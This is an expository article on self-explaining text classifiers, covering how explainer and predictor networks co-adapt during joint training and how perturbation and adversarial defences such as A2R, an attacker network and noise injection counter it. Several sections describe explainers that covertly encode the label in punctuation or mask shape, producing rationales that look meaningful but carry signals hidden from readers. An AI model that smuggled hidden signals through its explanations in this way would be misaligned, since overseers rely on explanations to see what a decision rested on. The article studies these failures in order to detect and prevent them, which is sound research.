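# Preventing explainers and predictors from co-adapting in self-explaining text models: perturbation, resampling and their costs

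## How a self-explaining text model works

Selective rationalization is a method of building text classifiers that explain their own decisions. A text classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a text: positive or negative for a film review, for instance. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and returns a label with no reason attached. Selective rationalization puts two networks in a row. The explainer picks out some words of the text, and the predictor receives only those words and gives the label. The picked words are the rationale, and they serve as the explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this select-then-predict design, and much later work modifies it. (They call the explainer a generator and the predictor an encoder; other papers say selector.)

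These models are appealing partly because nobody has to mark explanations in the training data. Lei and colleagues trained on texts and ratings alone, and the explainer learned from how well the predictor did with the words the explainer selected. But two networks that train together adjust to each other, and they can end up with rationales that produce the right label but mean nothing to a person. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, some of which disturb the rationale during training while others change how the two networks train. Their proponents disagree about which approach works.

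### From a review to a label

The first example in Lei and colleagues' paper is a review in which a beer gets five stars for its look and four for its smell. Suppose the task is to predict the rating for look. At one point the reviewer writes "i thought it was delicious. a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", then moves on to the carbonation and the aroma.

The explainer reads the entire review and gives each word a probability of selection, based on the word and those around it. It uses these probabilities to make a mask, a list with a one for each selected word and a zero for each of the others. For the eleven words just quoted, a good mask is 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1. Multiplying the text by the mask blanks out the words marked zero and leaves the rationale, which here is the phrase about the ruby red-amber color. The predictor uses that phrase to predict a rating of five stars, without receiving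 the word "delicious", which praises the taste.

In a test on beer reviews, the explainer selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of its selections were in sentences about the beer's appearance. The figure was 38.3% for a linear classifier restricted to a similar number of words and 80.6% for a network that weights words by attention. The test was lenient because any word in the right sentence counted as correct.

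### The training objective

Training looks for the settings of both networks that make one quantity as small as possible. In the notation of Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, lightly rearranged, it is

$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f_\omega(m\odot x),\,y\big)+\Omega(m)\Big], \qquad m=g_\theta(x).$$

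Here $D$ is the training set and $|D|$ is the number of examples in it. Each example is a text $x$ with its correct label $y$. The explainer $g$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces the mask $m$. The symbol $\odot$ means word-by-word multiplication, so $m\odot x$ is the masked text. The predictor is $f$, with parameters $\omega$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the predictor's probability for the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Lei and colleagues used squared error here because their targets were numerical ratings; cross-entropy is the usual choice when the targets are classes.

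The remaining term, $\Omega(m)$, penalizes long and fragmented rationales:

$$\Omega(m)=\lambda_1\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t+\lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}\left|m_t-m_{t-1}\right|.$$

The text has $l$ words, and $m_t$ is the mask's entry for word number $t$. The left-hand sum counts the selected words, the right-hand sum counts the places where the mask switches between zero and one, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two counts. Six adjacent words in the middle of a review cause two switches, while six isolated words cause twelve. Lei and colleagues used $\lambda_1=0.0003$ and $\lambda_2$ twice that, which gives a penalty of 0.003 for the adjacent words and 0.009 for the isolated ones. That difference is large, given that their best network with access to the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087.

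These weights are awkward to set. If they are too strong, the explainer may select nothing at all, or everything, as Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, point out. Many later papers therefore use a variant that Chang and colleagues proposed in 2020. It replaces the count of selected words with the distance between the selected share of the text and a target share $\alpha$:

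$$\lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t-\alpha\right|.$$

For example, Liu, Deng and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025) so that their explainers selected about 15% of each review. In either form, the penalties control only the length and shape of a rationale, and no term in the objective rewards a rationale for making sense to a reader.

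### Why the selection is hard to train

Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. Each parameter is then moved slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This does not work when the explainer makes a yes-or-no choice about each word. If it selects every word whose probability exceeds 0.5, raising a probability from 0.62 to 0.63 does not change the mask or the loss, so the gradient is zero. Ruggeri and Signorelli note that the mask can then stay the same over many training steps while the predictor keeps fitting to it.

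The usual way round the problem is to draw the mask at random, with each word's probability deciding how often it is selected. A single draw is still all or nothing, but the average loss over many draws changes smoothly with the probabilities. Nobody can compute that average exactly: a beer review of average length has about 145 words and so more than $10^{43}$ possible masks. Lei and colleagues estimated its gradient from a few sampled masks with the identity

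$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(m)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[c(m)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(m\mid x)\big],$$

where $c(m)$ is the total cost of a mask, $p_\theta(m\mid x)$ the probability that the explainer gives to that mask for text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over masks. In practice the procedure draws a few masks, scores them, and makes the cheap ones more likely relative to the expensive ones. This technique, REINFORCE, works but tends to be slow and unstable.

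Most later systems use the Gumbel-softmax trick instead. It adds random noise to the explainer's scores and replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation, so gradients can pass from the predictor back to the explainer. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) adopted it for faster and more stable training, and Liu and colleagues call it the most common choice in the field.

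When the explainer samples the rationale, the text that reaches the predictor is somewhat random even without a defence against co-adaptation. This randomness fades as the explainer's probabilities approach zero or one. Some systems don't sample. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) takes the 20% of words with the highest attention scores and trains the explainer through an additional predictor that receives a weighted version of the text.

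### What the design guarantees

The predictor receives only the rationale, so unselected words cannot contribute to its calculation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls this property "certification of exclusion". Methods that explain a finished classifier lack this property. They assign importance scores to words, and the scores may misrepresent what the classifier did. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of data sets and measures for this kind of model, treat select-then-predict systems as faithful by construction, assuming that the two parts are independent networks.

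This guarantee is limited because the explainer processes the whole text, and its choice of words can therefore carry information about words it left out. Brinner and Zarrieß observe that, in the extreme case, the explainer determines the label and signals it through the kind of word it selects, and the predictor does no real reasoning. The design also does not ensure that a rationale would convince anybody. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it shows what the prediction depended on, and plausible if it convinces a human that the prediction is right. A rationale of three commas could be faithful in the sense that it records the predictor's input, yet completely implausible.

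Co-adaptation occurs when the explainer and predictor come to rely on each other's quirks during joint training, until the rationale works for this particular predictor but not for a reader or another predictor. The cross-entropy loss doesn't reveal the problem because it measures only how well this predictor recovers the right label from this explainer's words. Detecting it requires an independent evaluator, either a person or a predictor that never trained on this explainer's output. If the evaluator cannot recover the label from the rationale, the information was encoded in a convention that only the explainer and predictor share. Co-adaptation can arise in several ways, some of which require only an unlucky start to training.

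### The measures

Accuracy, the share of test texts that receive the correct label, is a poor measure of the explanations. DeYoung and colleagues trained the Lei model on a reading-comprehension task twice, once with labels and human-marked rationales and once with labels alone. The prediction scores were nearly equal, at 0.655 and 0.648. Overlap with the human rationales was 0.456 when the model was trained on them and zero when it was not, because rationale training had collapsed in the second run.

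Rationale F1 measures that overlap. Precision $P$ is the share of selected words that human annotators also marked, recall $R$ is the share of marked words that the explainer selected, and $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, which papers often multiply by 100. Annotators do not agree perfectly. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with a reference annotation, F1 was about 80 on movie reviews, 75 on the reading-comprehension task and 87 on a fact-checking task.

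The length of the rationale also limits the score. Annotators marked 18.5% of the words in the beer reviews as relevant to appearance and 8.5% of those in the hotel reviews as relevant to location. An explainer that selects 15% of the words can therefore reach an F1 of at most about 90 on the beer reviews and about 72 on the hotel reviews. Scores are comparable only between methods that are tested on the same data and select similar amounts of text.

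Two further measures concern faithfulness. Write $p(\cdot)$ for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, $x$ for the full text and $r$ for the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r),$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text with the rationale removed. If a model is 90% confident on the full text, 30% confident without the rationale and 85% confident on the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good, and so, confusingly, is low sufficiency.

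I would not lean on either number here.

A predictor trained only on rationales has not been trained on full texts or leftovers, so its confidence on them is hard to interpret. DeYoung and colleagues omitted both scores for select-then-predict models and called measuring faithfulness an open question. Storek and colleagues do report them, but all their values lie within about 0.05 of zero, which makes the methods hard to tell apart.

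The last measure is the spread across seeds. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different rationales. Storek and colleagues and Liu and colleagues train each model from five seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. The spread can be large with no defence in place. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the plain select-then-predict model had a mean rationale F1 of 65.8 on beer aroma, with a standard deviation of 10.4. A difference of three or four points between methods on that data could easily be due to chance.

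### The test data

Most experiments use the same few data sets. The figures below for beer and hotel reviews come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest come from DeYoung and colleagues.

| Data set | What the label states | Training examples | Share of text that annotators marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance, aroma, palate | good or bad on that aspect | 33,782; 30,338; 27,304 | 18.5%; 15.6%; 12.4% |
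| Hotel: location, service, cleanliness | good or bad on that aspect | 14,472; 101,484; 150,098 | 8.5%; 11.5%; 8.9% |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 1,600 | 9.4% |
| MultiRC | whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 24,029 | 17.4% |
| FEVER | whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 97,957 | 20.0% |

The beer reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate. SNAP's *web BeerAdvocate*, a Stanford data page, lists 1,586,259 of them, written between 1998 and 2011, with separate ratings for each aspect of the beer. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a classifier can predict a beer's appearance rating from praise of its taste. Lei and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting reviews in which the ratings diverge. For appearance, the annotated test set has 923 positive reviews and only 13 negative ones, so a rationale score on it mostly reflects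 favourable reviews. The hotel test sets are balanced, but the plain model already labels more than 96% of hotel reviews correctly, so no defence can add much accuracy there.

Annotators marked phrases in the movie reviews and whole sentences in MultiRC and FEVER. How much they mark depends on the instructions. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence in a sample of movie reviews, annotators marked 19%, about twice the figure in the table.

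BeerAdvocate later asked for its data to be removed. Storek and colleagues reported in 2023 that researchers could no longer access the beer reviews. To test noise injection, their defence that replaces words of the rationale with random ones, they built a replacement dataset from 50,000 unannotated film reviews for training and validation and 2,000 annotated ones for testing. Liu and colleagues still used the beer reviews in 2025 to test vicinal perturbation, their defence that swaps selected words for others in the text. They described the reviews as the most important data in the field. As a result, the original tests of the two defences have only the MultiRC and FEVER datasets in common.

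## How the two parts come to rely on signals a reader cannot see

Researchers have several explanations for why joint training can settle on rationales that mean nothing to a person. Some think the explainer predicts the label itself and encodes it in the words it selects. Others think the explainer happens to select poor words early in training, and the two networks then reinforce that choice. A more recent explanation is that selecting words can itself create a correlation between a meaningless word and a label, even when the two are unrelated in the original data.

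### A code for the label

The standard example of a code is an explainer that selects a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. Yu, Chang and colleagues gave this example in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), but they had set out to solve a different problem. When the explainer selected 10% of each beer review, the predictor classified the beer's appearance correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a classifier given the full text. The researchers suspected that the explainer did badly because it had to find evidence without access to the label. So they trained a classifier on the full text and gave its predicted label to the explainer as an extra input.

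Accuracy rose to 87.1%, but the precision of the rationales fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. This is probably because once the explainer has the answer, the easiest way to lower the loss is to transmit it to the predictor. Any consistent difference between the rationales for the two labels can transmit it. In the paper's toy case, the explainer selects the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The predictor can then be right every time, with the lowest possible length penalty.

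The 2019 paper gives the punctuation code only as an example of what an explainer could do, but later papers often treat it as something that happened. Storek and colleagues, for example, write that the explainer developed it. The rationale that the 2019 paper prints from the explainer with the label doesn't fit the code. The explainer selected ". looks", "no" and "no" from a negative review, although a full stop in the code means positive.

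The researchers trained a separate predictor on the words that the explainer had left out, using shorter texts that contained only the sentences about appearance. This predictor should do poorly if the rationale contains the real evidence. Its accuracy was 74.6% on the words left out by the plain explainer, 85.8% on those left out by the explainer that received the label, and 83.1% when the selection was random. The eight or so words that the label-fed explainer selected were therefore no more important to the review than random ones, yet its own predictor used them to get 87.0% right. To fix this, the researchers trained the leftover predictor alongside the other networks and penalized the explainer whenever the leftover predictor did well. In the 10% test, this brought precision back to 85.7% but lowered accuracy by about one point.

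In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that an explainer that reads the whole text and trains on the task can work out the label without being given it. The model is meant to select words and then predict from them, but it may instead make a hidden prediction first, then select words, then make a second prediction that repeats the hidden one. They call the result a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a form that a reader would not expect. The shape of the mask could carry the label, as could the number of commas or capital letters. If the explainer selects evidence for every class except one, a rationale with no evidence in it signals that class. A code of this kind lowers the loss just as well as a real explanation, so training does not discourage it.

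They tested whether such signals occur by trying to predict a trained system's decisions from its masks alone, without the words. On IMDb film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the masks from Lei and colleagues' model predicted 69.1% of its decisions. On news articles with four topics, they predicted 41.4%, against 25% for guessing. On questions about clinical trials, the masks did no better than chance.

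Jacovi and Goldberg add that a signal in the mask does not prove that the predictor uses it. A mask might also beat chance without joint training, because it has one entry for each word and so reveals the length of the text, and because people may put praise and criticism in different places. Jacovi and Goldberg ran the same test on FRESH, a system that trains its two parts separately so that the explainer cannot adjust to the predictor. Its masks also beat chance on all six data sets, though they reached only 54.2% on film reviews. The gap between 54.2% and 69.1% is probably a better guide to how much joint training adds than the gap between 50% and 69.1%. Punctuation was a weaker signal. Counts of punctuation marks and capitals in the rationale, together with its length, predicted 57.8% of the decisions on film reviews, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full text.

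A hidden decision can also produce a rationale that looks reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that calls a movie about Iran interesting but says the writer was "disappointed" that it was so short. If "Iran" goes with negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed" does, the explainer can reach a negative verdict because of "Iran" and then select "disappointed". Since the explainer selects that word only after reaching a negative verdict, the predictor can rely on the word as a sign of that verdict. An independent evaluator would easily recover the label from this rationale, so the usual test for co-adaptation would miss the problem.

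### Interlocking

A code requires an explainer that can work out the label, but training can also fail when the explainer has worked out very little. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a text of two sentences, A and B, from which the explainer passes only one to the predictor. Sentence A is more informative about the label. If the explainer happens to start with B, the predictor trains only on B and becomes good at using it. If the explainer then tries A, the predictor does badly because it has not been trained on sentences like A. The loss rises, so the explainer returns to B, and the predictor trains on B even more.

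Training the explainer and predictor resembles a game in which both players receive the same payoff. The payoffs in this table are negative losses, so higher is better.

| | Predictor fits A | Predictor fits B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer selects A | −1 | −10 |
| Explainer selects B | −20 | −2 |

The payoff in the bottom-right cell is −2. It drops to −10 if only the explainer switches to A, and to −20 if only the predictor does. Both would have to switch at once to reach −1, and nothing in the training coordinates that.

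A gradual change doesn't help either. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts from which the explainer selects A, and suppose that the only two predictors available are those in the table. The lowest achievable loss is then

$$L^*(\pi)=\min\big(20-19\pi,\;\;2+8\pi\big).$$

The lowest average loss any predictor can reach is 2 when the explainer always selects B. It rises to about 7.3 when the explainer selects A two times out of three, then falls to 1 when it always selects A. Training that starts at B and lowers this loss in small steps therefore never reaches A. The general proof by Yu and colleagues uses the same kind of curve. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. The minimum of many straight lines is a concave curve, which bulges upward, so its low points lie at the ends, where the explainer always makes the same choice. A concave curve need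 not have a low point at both ends, so the theorem shows that traps can exist, but experiments are needed to find how often training falls into them.

Their remedy, A2R (short for attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor during training. The explainer gives each part of the text a weight, and the weights add up to one. The parts with the highest weights form the rationale, which goes to the ordinary predictor. The second predictor receives the whole text, with each part scaled by its weight. An explainer that puts 90% of the weight on B still lets some of A through, so this predictor can learn what A is worth and the gradient can shift weight toward it. With $L_r$ as the loss of the ordinary predictor and $L_a$ as that of the second one, the networks minimize

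$$\text{ordinary predictor: } L_r+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS},\qquad \text{explainer and second predictor: } L_a+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two predictors' output probabilities are. This term discourages the second predictor from relying on words that the rationale leaves out. Only the ordinary predictor is used after training, so unselected words still cannot enter its calculation. Yu and colleagues prove that the soft version of the loss has no such hill under certain conditions, but acknowledge that some of those conditions may be impossible to check in practice.

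An experiment testing A2R deliberately biased the predictor toward mostly irrelevant text by first training it alone on the first sentence of each beer review, for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. The experiment then added a new explainer and trained the whole system to judge aroma or palate. The first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance, and it contains the evidence for aroma or palate in at most 0.5% of the test reviews.

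| Aspect and number of skewed passes | Plain model: rationale F1 | Plain model: first sentence selected | A2R: rationale F1 | A2R: first sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Aroma, 15 | 49.3 | 31.2% | 51.7 | 35.7% |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 | 83.1% | 27.7 | 58.0% |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |

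A2R escaped the trap far more often than the plain model, but it failed under the strongest skew on palate. Yu and colleagues reran that case with $\lambda$ set to zero, so the explainer trained on soft attention alone. This should remove the trap entirely, but that run also failed, with an F1 of 2.2. They suspect that after 20 passes the predictor's gradients had become too small to be useful.

In another test, they added a misleading clue by putting a comma or a full stop at the start of each review. The mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time, which made it less reliable than the real evidence. On palate, the plain model's F1 was 47.3 at 70% and 0.6 at 75%, where it selected the first sentence every time. A2R scored 50.1 and 47.9 at the same settings. The punctuation is a clue in the data, not a code the explainer invented, but the outcome looks the same to a reader once the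 two networks rely on it.

The skew can also start in the explainer. *FR* (2022) tests this on beer palate at four degrees of skew. From the mildest skew to the strongest, the plain model's F1 fell from 43.9 to 8.8, while its accuracy barely changed, from 87.2% to 87.6%. In the system *FR* proposes, the explainer and predictor share the layers that read the text, and F1 fell only from 59.6 to 51.0. When Yu and colleagues skewed the predictor instead, also on palate, 20 skewed passes left the plain model at 75.6% accuracy, compared with 83.8% in normal training. An explainer that sends the label in code gives the predictor better evidence than the wrong sentence does, which would explain why accuracy held up in the *FR* test.

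These experiments all start from conditions an engineer would normally avoid. On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate, but made no difference on appearance. Yu and colleagues found signs of interlocking in the plain model's training on the two aspects that improved. During the first seven training passes, the plain model selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of the examples. They saw nothing comparable on appearance. The gains look smaller when BERT, a pretrained language model, processes the text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reproduces figures in which A2R beats the plain model by two to six F1 points, with every score below 30.

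A2R also still rewards the explainer for passing the label to the predictors in code. An explainer that has inferred the label can encode it in the weights as easily as in a mask, and both predictors would then agree and have a low loss. Storek and colleagues added noise injection to A2R rather than treating A2R as sufficient.

### Correlations that the selection creates

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports an experiment in which the explainer's objective included only the penalties on length and shape, not prediction, so it selected an essentially random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments to judge aroma reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor with the full text. When given the same fragments, the full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate. The fragments contained little real opinion, so the first predictor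 must have relied on something else in them.

Overfitting is part of the answer, since the 95% did not carry over to the validation data. The 58% may also be too low, because the full-text predictor was not trained on fragments and might have missed opinions in them. The experiment still shows that a predictor can score well during training on rationales that contain almost nothing, and those scores guide what the explainer selects next. It doesn't show on its own that random selection creates a signal that would help with new reviews.

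The paper's explanation of what follows rests on a point about conditional probability. Suppose that there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews and that every one of them contains full stops. A full stop then says nothing about the label. Now suppose that an explainer early in training happens to select a lone full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Then

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{full stop in the text})=0.5,\qquad P(\text{positive}\mid\text{full stop selected})=\frac{60}{60+40}=0.6.$$

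The predictor trains on the selections alone, so it learns that a full stop is mildly positive. Joint training then pushes the explainer to select full stops more often from positive reviews and less often from negative ones, and a 60 to 40 split can become 90 to 10. The initial imbalance arose by chance, since the original data contained no misleading clue and the explainer did not need the label at the start. In one example from the paper, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, the plain model's entire rationale for a positive review is a single full stop.

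Their remedy is a third network, the attacker. It selects words from the same text with the aim of making the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker has a harder job, because many negative reviews contain none. The predictor then trains to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects. For two classes, coded as zero and one, and with $f$ for the predictor, $g$ for the explainer's mask and $a$ for the attacker's, the losses are

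$$\text{attacker: } \mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f(a(x)\odot x),\,1-y\big),$$

$$\text{explainer and predictor: } \mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f(g(x)\odot x),\,y\big)+\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f(a(x)\odot x),\,(0.5,\,0.5)\big).$$

The last term changes only the predictor. The two sets of updates alternate, so the attacker keeps searching for new weaknesses as the old ones disappear.

An obvious worry is that many reviews are mixed. In a negative review with a few kind words, the attacker will select the kind words, and the predictor will train to be undecided about genuine praise. The researchers work out how much harm this does. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive texts that contain a given piece of praise and $P_2$ the share of negative texts that do. If the explainer selects it from the former and the attacker from the latter, the predictor's probability that it is positive settles at

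$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}.$$

As long as praise is at least as common in positive texts as in negative ones, this is 0.75 or more. The predictor still gives the right label, but with less confidence.

Attacks on the plain model succeeded at a very high rate, which suggests that its predictor had learned to respond to patterns unrelated to the label. With the remedy in place, the success rate was around 50%, the same as guessing. Adding the attacker to the plain model also improved its rationales, raising F1 in all 12 comparisons by an average of 5.2 points. The comparisons covered six sets of beer and hotel reviews, with three rationale lengths for the beer reviews. Adding the attacker to *FR*'s system raised F1 in all 12 again, by an average of 2.5 points. The plain model's accuracy improved or stayed within half a point of its original level.

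All these text experiments used a single seed. Rationale scores can vary widely between seeds, so the size of any one gain is unreliable. The consistent direction of the 24 comparisons is better evidence, although the comparisons are not independent because they share data and a seed.

### What each diagnosis implies for a defence

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* treats the earlier failures as instances of its own problem. This works reasonably well for codes, since a full stop that stands for "positive" is the same code whether it began with a hidden prediction or by accident. It works less well for interlocking. The first sentence of a beer review is real text about the beer, and it predicts the aroma rating to some degree because a beer's ratings are correlated, not because of how the text was selected.

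The choice of defence depends on which problem is the main one. If it is a code, the natural response is to damage whatever carries it. Storek and colleagues take this approach, injecting noise into the unimportant words. This should do less for a system stuck on the first sentence, because the content words would mostly survive and the predictor would remain unfamiliar with the rest of the review. To address interlocking, the predictor needs experience of words that the explainer does not currently select. Swapping words within the text and training on random selections both provide this, but the 95% result shows that a predictor can also fit random fragments without learning anything useful from them. If the problem is accidents of selection, variety may not be enough, and the predictor needs examples in which the same meaningless word appears under the opposite label.

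Training the two parts separately would remove the feedback that all these accounts depend on, because the explainer could no longer adjust to the predictor's behavior, good or bad. But the explainer would still read the whole text, and FRESH's masks predicted its decisions better than chance even without joint training.

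## The case for replacing words in the explanation with noise

Storek and colleagues published noise injection in July 2023 as a way to keep the explainer and predictor from developing a private code. During training, the method replaces some of the less important words in the rationale with random words from the vocabulary, and the predictor labels the altered version. It needs no extra network or loss term, so it is easy to add to an existing system.

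### An argument from repeated rounds

Storek and colleagues describe joint training as a game with many rounds. The explainer learns about the predictor only from which selections led to a low loss in earlier rounds. Its parameters gradually come to contain a picture of how the predictor responds, including quirks that a person would never notice. In round $i$, the explainer looks for the mask

$$\arg\min_{m}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde f_i(m\odot x)\big)\big],$$

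where $\tilde f_i$ is the picture of the predictor that it has built up over the previous $i-1$ rounds. If a quirk lowers the expected loss, the explainer will use it. Storek and colleagues accordingly define an implausible rationale as one that gives a person no reason to expect the label but improves the prediction at that point in training.

Adding noise between the two networks is meant to make what the explainer learns about the predictor useless where it depends on quirks. Suppose the explainer has learned that full stops push the predictor toward "positive". It selects some full stops from a positive review, but the noise turns a few of them into random words, so the predictor does not respond as expected and the loss is higher. The next update then makes the explainer less likely to select full stops again. A phrase such as "cast perfectly" should survive the noise more often and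 remain useful. Storek and colleagues therefore expect what the explainer learns about the predictor to stay more consistent from round to round, because the explainer gains less by adapting to the predictor's latest quirk.

Replacing words with noise works only if the noise damages codes more than real evidence. Whether it does depends on how the method decides which words are unimportant.

### Which words the noise replaces

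The method ranks words by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. This is a standard measure of how distinctive a word is for a particular text:

$$\text{TF-IDF}(w,d)=\mathrm{TF}(w,d)\,\times\,\log\frac{N}{n_w}.$$

TF is how often the word $w$ occurs in the text $d$, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $n_w$ is the number of texts that contain $w$. A word scores high if it is frequent in this text and rare elsewhere. A word that occurs in every text scores zero, because the logarithm of one is zero. For example, "Romeo" occurs in only one of Shakespeare's 37 plays and is highly distinctive there, while "good" occurs in all of them and scores zero.

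The replacement rule comes from Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, who had a different purpose. They trained classifiers with very few labeled examples, partly by requiring the same prediction for a text and for an altered copy of it. For topic classification they needed alterations that left the informative words in place, so they replaced mostly words with low TF-IDF scores. Storek and colleagues apply the same rule to rationales. If $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, $s_{\max}$ the highest score in the text, $|d|$ the number of words in the text and $p$ the replacement level, then the probability of replacing word $i$ is

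$$q_i=p\,|d|\;\frac{s_{\max}-s_i}{\sum_{j\in d}(s_{\max}-s_j)}.$$

The rule divides a word's distance from the top score by the average distance in the text, then multiplies the result by the replacement level $p$. For a four-word text with an average distance of 0.6 and $p = 0.2$, it divides each word's distance by 0.6 and multiplies the result by 0.2.

| TF-IDF score | Distance from the top score | Replacement probability |
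|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities average 0.2, so $p$ sets the average share of words replaced. The noise never replaces the top-scoring word. When $p$ is high, the formula can give values above one (1.05 for the first two words if $p$ is 0.7), so Xie and colleagues cap them at one.

These probabilities depend only on the texts, so the program computes them once, before training. Each time a text comes up in training, the program randomly decides whether to replace each word in the rationale, using that word's probability, and picks any substitutes from the vocabulary. It makes these random choices anew each time, so the predictor receives a slightly different version of the same rationale on every pass through the data.

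If the noise put "dreadful" into the rationale of a positive review, the predictor would train on a misleading example. The method therefore avoids keywords, again following Xie and colleagues. It gives every word in the vocabulary a score $S$, its average frequency across the collection multiplied by its IDF, and draws each word with probability proportional to $S_{\max}-S$. With three candidates that score 0, 2 and 10, the weights are 10, 8 and 0, so the method picks the first 56% of the time, the second 44% of the time and the third never. The calculation doesn't use the labels and is based on the assumption that words which are both frequent and distinctive are likely to indicate a label.

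After training, the noise is switched off and the predictor receives exactly the words the explainer selected, so unselected words still cannot affect its calculation.

The four-word example makes the rule look more selective than it usually is. In a 100-word film review, a character's name might score 1.0 because it occurs several times there and almost nowhere else, while 50 words score 0.2 and the other 49 score zero. At a replacement level of 0.2, the replacement probability would be 0.22 for the words that score zero and 0.18 for those that score 0.2. One very distinctive word thus gives all the others similar replacement probabilities, so an informative adjective may be almost as likely to be replaced as "the".

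TF-IDF also measures how distinctive a word is rather than how well it predicts the label. "Good" and "bad" are common in film reviews, so they score low. "Not" probably scores lower still, even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Noise at this level cannot rule out a code either. If a full stop has a replacement probability of 0.22, a signal of one full stop gets through 78% of the time. With three full stops, at least one gets through about 99% of the time, and an explainer that selects a fifth of a long review has plenty of room for repetition. Each substitute also takes the position of the word it replaces, so the mask doesn't change, and a code based on the positions of the selected words, which Jacovi and Goldberg worried about, would still work. The argument for noise therefore gives a reason to expect some improvement, but experiments have to show whether noise makes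 codes unreliable enough that the explainer selects real evidence instead.

### What happened to the rationales

Storek and colleagues built their system on A2R, in which a second predictor helps train the explainer. They made two changes that should make co-adaptation more likely. They replaced the explainer's fixed word vectors and single scoring layer with BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. For the film reviews, they also let the explainer select single words, which makes it easier to pick useless ones such as "a". The version of A2R they started from selected pairs of neighboring words. In MultiRC and FEVER, where annotators marked whole sentences, the explainer selected whole sentences.

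The table gives the average rationale F1 over five seeds, with a replacement level tuned for each data set.

| Data set | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER movie reviews | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| MultiRC | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| FEVER | 36.7 | 39.5 |

The gains were statistically significant at the 1% level on MultiRC, the 5% level on FEVER and only the 10% level on the movie reviews. The movie review gain was still larger than the gain from adding BERT, since the original A2R scored 34.9 on the same reviews.

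Precision and recall both rose on all three data sets. On MultiRC, for example, precision went from 18.5 to 22.6 and recall from 21.9 to 26.9. The system always selects the top fifth of the text, so the scores rose because the explainer more often chose the parts that annotators had marked, not because it selected more text.

The MultiRC result looks less impressive when compared with random selection. Annotators marked 17.4% of the text in that data set, so an explainer that picked a fifth of it at random would have a precision of about 17, a recall of about 20 and an F1 of about 19. The model without noise did no better than chance. Noise raised its score above that level, but most of the selected text was still wrong. On FEVER, random selection would have an F1 of about 20, so the model had found much of the evidence even without noise.

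Storek and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen reviews and found that the model trained with noise tended to select longer stretches of text where the other model selected isolated words. In a review of *Proof of Life*, it highlighted whole phrases of praise. Longer stretches are easier to read, and they generally did not reduce precision, although one included an irrelevant part of the previous sentence. A score that compares whole stretches of text rather than individual words also rose from 30.9 to 34.4 on the ERASER reviews.

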